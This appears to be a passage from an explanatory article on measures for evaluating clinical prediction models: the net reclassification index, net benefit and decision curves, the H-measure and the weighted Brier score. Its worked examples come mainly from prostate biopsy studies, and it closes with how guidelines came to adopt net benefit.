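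The two sides now give similar advice. Kerr and colleagues recommend reporting the changes in sensitivity and specificity separately, under those names, and advise against an NRI with three or more categories because it counts every upward move the same. For a single number, they prefer the improvement in net benefit. Leening and Pencina also want the two components reported separately, and suggest combining them with the weighted NRI, net benefit or a similar measure that weights missed cases against false alarms by a suitable ratio. They would keep the plain NRI for when no meaningful threshold exists, with the cut-off set at the event rate.

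### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), as part of the method of that name. They wanted to measure the consequences of using a model without collecting extra data on costs or quality of life. Their first example was predicting whether prostate cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles, but the usual example is deciding whether a man should have a prostate biopsy.

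Suppose a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The analyst flags every man whose predicted risk is at least 20% and calculates net benefit with R = 4, then repeats both steps at other thresholds, adjusting R each time. The decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with separate lines for biopsying everyone and biopsying no one.

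*Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone* reports a model's net benefit at three thresholds for men with mildly raised results on a blood test for prostate cancer. It gives the net benefit of biopsying everyone only at the 30% threshold, but the other two figures can be calculated from the share of men with significant cancer, about 24%.

| Threshold | R | Model | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
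|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.049 | −0.088 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.016 | −0.27 | 0 |

For a man with a threshold of 20%, the relevant comparison is with biopsying everyone. The model's net benefit is 0.034 higher, which is equivalent to avoiding about 14 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. For a man with a threshold of 40%, the relevant comparison is with having no biopsy, and the model adds very little. Neither man has to accept a ratio that the researchers chose. However, these results come from the data used to build the model, and the net benefit was limited in the 63 men held back for validation.

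Net benefit also shows which model to use when AUC and calibration favor different ones. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for predicting cancer on biopsy. The one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated, and a doctor can't tell from those two facts which to choose. Net benefit reflects both properties at the thresholds where the doctor would act.

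### Objections to decision curves

Analysts decide which weights readers can choose from. *Modified Predictive Model and Nomogram by Incorporating Prebiopsy Biparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that its models beat a blood test at thresholds from 5% to 80%. At 80%, an unnecessary biopsy counts as four times as bad as a missed cancer, which few patients or doctors are likely to believe. The study of men with mildly raised results includes 30% among its "clinically relevant thresholds", although that figure came from applying Youden's index to the data, not from anyone's view of the harms.

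Defenders can answer that a wide range does little harm, because a reader can ignore the implausible part of the curve but cannot remove a ratio hidden inside an index. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals* reasonably shows a range because the risk at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile is uncertain. The defenders' answer is convincing when one model is better throughout the plausible range. If the curves cross within it, the choice of model depends on the ratio, and someone has to find out what patients or clinicians think the ratio should be.

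*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) describes one way to elicit thresholds from doctors. Researchers teach them the reasoning behind thresholds, show them patients with estimated risks, and ask whom they would treat. Elicitation is easy to leave out because an analyst can publish a curve that looks complete without it.

The curves are also easy to misread. The study with the 5% to 80% range states that, at a 20% threshold, 32 of every 100 men using its best model "will benefit without detriment to anyone else". A net benefit of 0.32 means the model's results are as good as finding 32 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Some men would still have unnecessary biopsies, and the formula subtracts one cancer for every four such biopsies. Readers may also wrongly pick the threshold where the curve is highest. Net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, because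 each false alarm counts for more, so comparing the curve's height at 20% and 40% doesn't show which threshold is right. Vickers and colleagues suggest relabelling the axes "benefit" and "preference" to make this clearer.

Zhu and colleagues also object that each point on a decision curve assumes that everyone has the same threshold. In their example, a young cancer patient might reasonably want surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%, because the young patient has more years to gain. Separate curves for each age group would solve this when the groups are known in advance, but not when preferences vary for reasons the analyst cannot see.

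The second objection is that net benefit at one threshold cannot detect distortion elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues took a perfectly calibrated model, pushed every risk above 30% higher and every risk below 30% lower, and found that net benefit at a 30% threshold stayed at 0.384. The two models are equally good for a clinic that acts only at 30%. A curve covering other thresholds would reveal the distortion, since the altered model gives a patient with a true risk of 30% a prediction of 54%. On average, the distorted model cannot beat the accurate one on net benefit, as it could on the NRI.

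### Averaging over many ratios

When two decision curves cross, researchers may still want one number for each model. They can average the expected loss over many ratios, but then they must decide how much weight to give each ratio.

The AUC already contains such an average. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, if a clinic always uses the best cut-off for its ratio, the AUC is a rescaled average of the expected loss over all thresholds. In the formula Zhu and colleagues give, each threshold is weighted by the number of people whose predicted risk is at that level. If one model puts nearly everyone close to 1%, its AUC mostly reflects ratios around 99. If another spreads the same people between 0% and 20%, its AUC also gives weight to ratios as low as 4. Comparing the two AUCs therefore judges the models by different ratios, although the patients and the harms are the same.

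This is a strong objection to using the AUC to summarize decisions, but not to its ordinary use as a measure of ranking, which involves no ratio. Flores and colleagues list at least a dozen ways to interpret the AUC.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. The weights come from a beta distribution, an adjustable curve over thresholds from 0 to 1. Someone has to choose where to centre the curve by judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The score runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. It does not measure calibration, because it assumes that the clinic finds the best cut-off for each ratio of these two harms.

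The weighted Brier score applies the same idea to the predicted probabilities as they stand, so it also penalises poor calibration. The ordinary Brier score is equivalent to an average that weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally, so half of its weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Zhu and colleagues replace the equal weights with a beta distribution. Two of their examples peak at a threshold of 12.5%, where a missed case counts seven times as much as a false alarm. The table shows the range of ratios that each choice covers, leaving out 10% of the weight at each end.

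| Weights | Ratio at the peak | Ratio at the average threshold | Ratios covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ordinary Brier score) | none | 1 | 0.11 to 9 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 7 | 4 | 1.7 to 15 |
| Beta(3, 15) | 7 | 5 | 2.5 to 14 |

A doctor who asked for "about 7" might be surprised that the average threshold corresponds to 4 or 5. Zhu and colleagues say that the exact curve need not matter. In data on men under surveillance for prostate cancer, both curves ranked the models the same way, while the ordinary Brier score ranked them differently. Zhu and colleagues suggest using doctors' treatment decisions to build the whole distribution of thresholds, though they acknowledge that analysts often set these curves by vague rules of thumb.

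Flores and colleagues think that few doctors could say how spread out a beta distribution should be. They ask instead for the lowest and highest prevalence likely where the model will be used, which experts, surveys or earlier estimates can supply. Their score fixes the cost ratio and averages net benefit over that range, giving equal weight to equal steps in the log odds. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

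This shifts the expert's task to choosing the cost ratio that the score still needs. For their running example of syphilis, Flores and colleagues say that unnecessary treatment is 10 to 100 times less costly than a missed infection, and use 1/30 "for exposition". That is close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, but the corresponding threshold is 9.1% if a missed infection is 10 times as costly, 3.2% if it is 30 times and 1.0% if it is 100 times.

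The choice of ratio matters as much as the prevalence because the expected cost multiplies the ratio by the odds of disease, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect on which model is best. If prevalence could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, the score averages over that tenfold range but does not account for the equally large uncertainty about the ratio. Flores and colleagues explain that averaging over both produces formulas that are hard to compute and interpret. Their one application to patient data, on deaths in intensive care, compares groups of patients by accuracy, so it does not test the syphilis ratio.

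### What adoption rested on

The theory behind net benefit existed long before most medical researchers used it. Kerr and colleagues trace the measure to an article on scoring predictions that Charles Peirce published in 1884, and doctors had the threshold argument from the 1970s. The NRI spread without such a foundation. It was easy to calculate, came with a significance test and often gave a clear result where the AUC did not. *Net Reclassification Index* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2009 American Heart Association statement by Hlatky and colleagues for the view that the NRI was more sensitive to clinically important changes. That statement probably helped the index in cardiology, where it was most popular.

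The proofs against the NRI changed statisticians' advice more than researchers' practice. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found 23 studies that reported an NRI, with values from −0.083 to 0.785. It judged only about half of the reclassification analyses appropriate, yet about two-thirds of the studies drew strong conclusions from the NRI. Research on better ways to estimate the NRI continued in 2025 with *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*.

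Net benefit had persistent advocates who wrote for doctors as well as statisticians. In 2010 Vickers and Pencina joined Steyerberg and others in writing *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, which set the new measures beside the traditional ones in a shared framework. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* then explained the method in the BMJ, a general medical journal. Free software made decision curves easy to draw. The RDocumentation page for one such package, *ggDCA*, takes its introduction almost word for word from the 2006 abstract. The package has only 24 downloads a month, so it cannot explain much of the method's spread.

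TRIPOD+AI, a later checklist for reporting prediction models (2024), names clinical utility, alongside discrimination and calibration, as an example of what to measure. The 2025 guidance by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assesses 32 measures by whether a model that predicts the true risks would get the best score, and whether the measure properly weighs missed cases against false alarms. F1 fails both tests and net benefit passes both. The guidance lists net benefit, with a decision curve, among the essential things to report.

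Neither document sets a ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers who classify patients should explain how they chose their thresholds, but citing Youden's index is enough. Leaving the ratio open may have made net benefit easier to adopt, since a journal or guideline can require a decision curve without anyone having to agree on how bad a missed case is.
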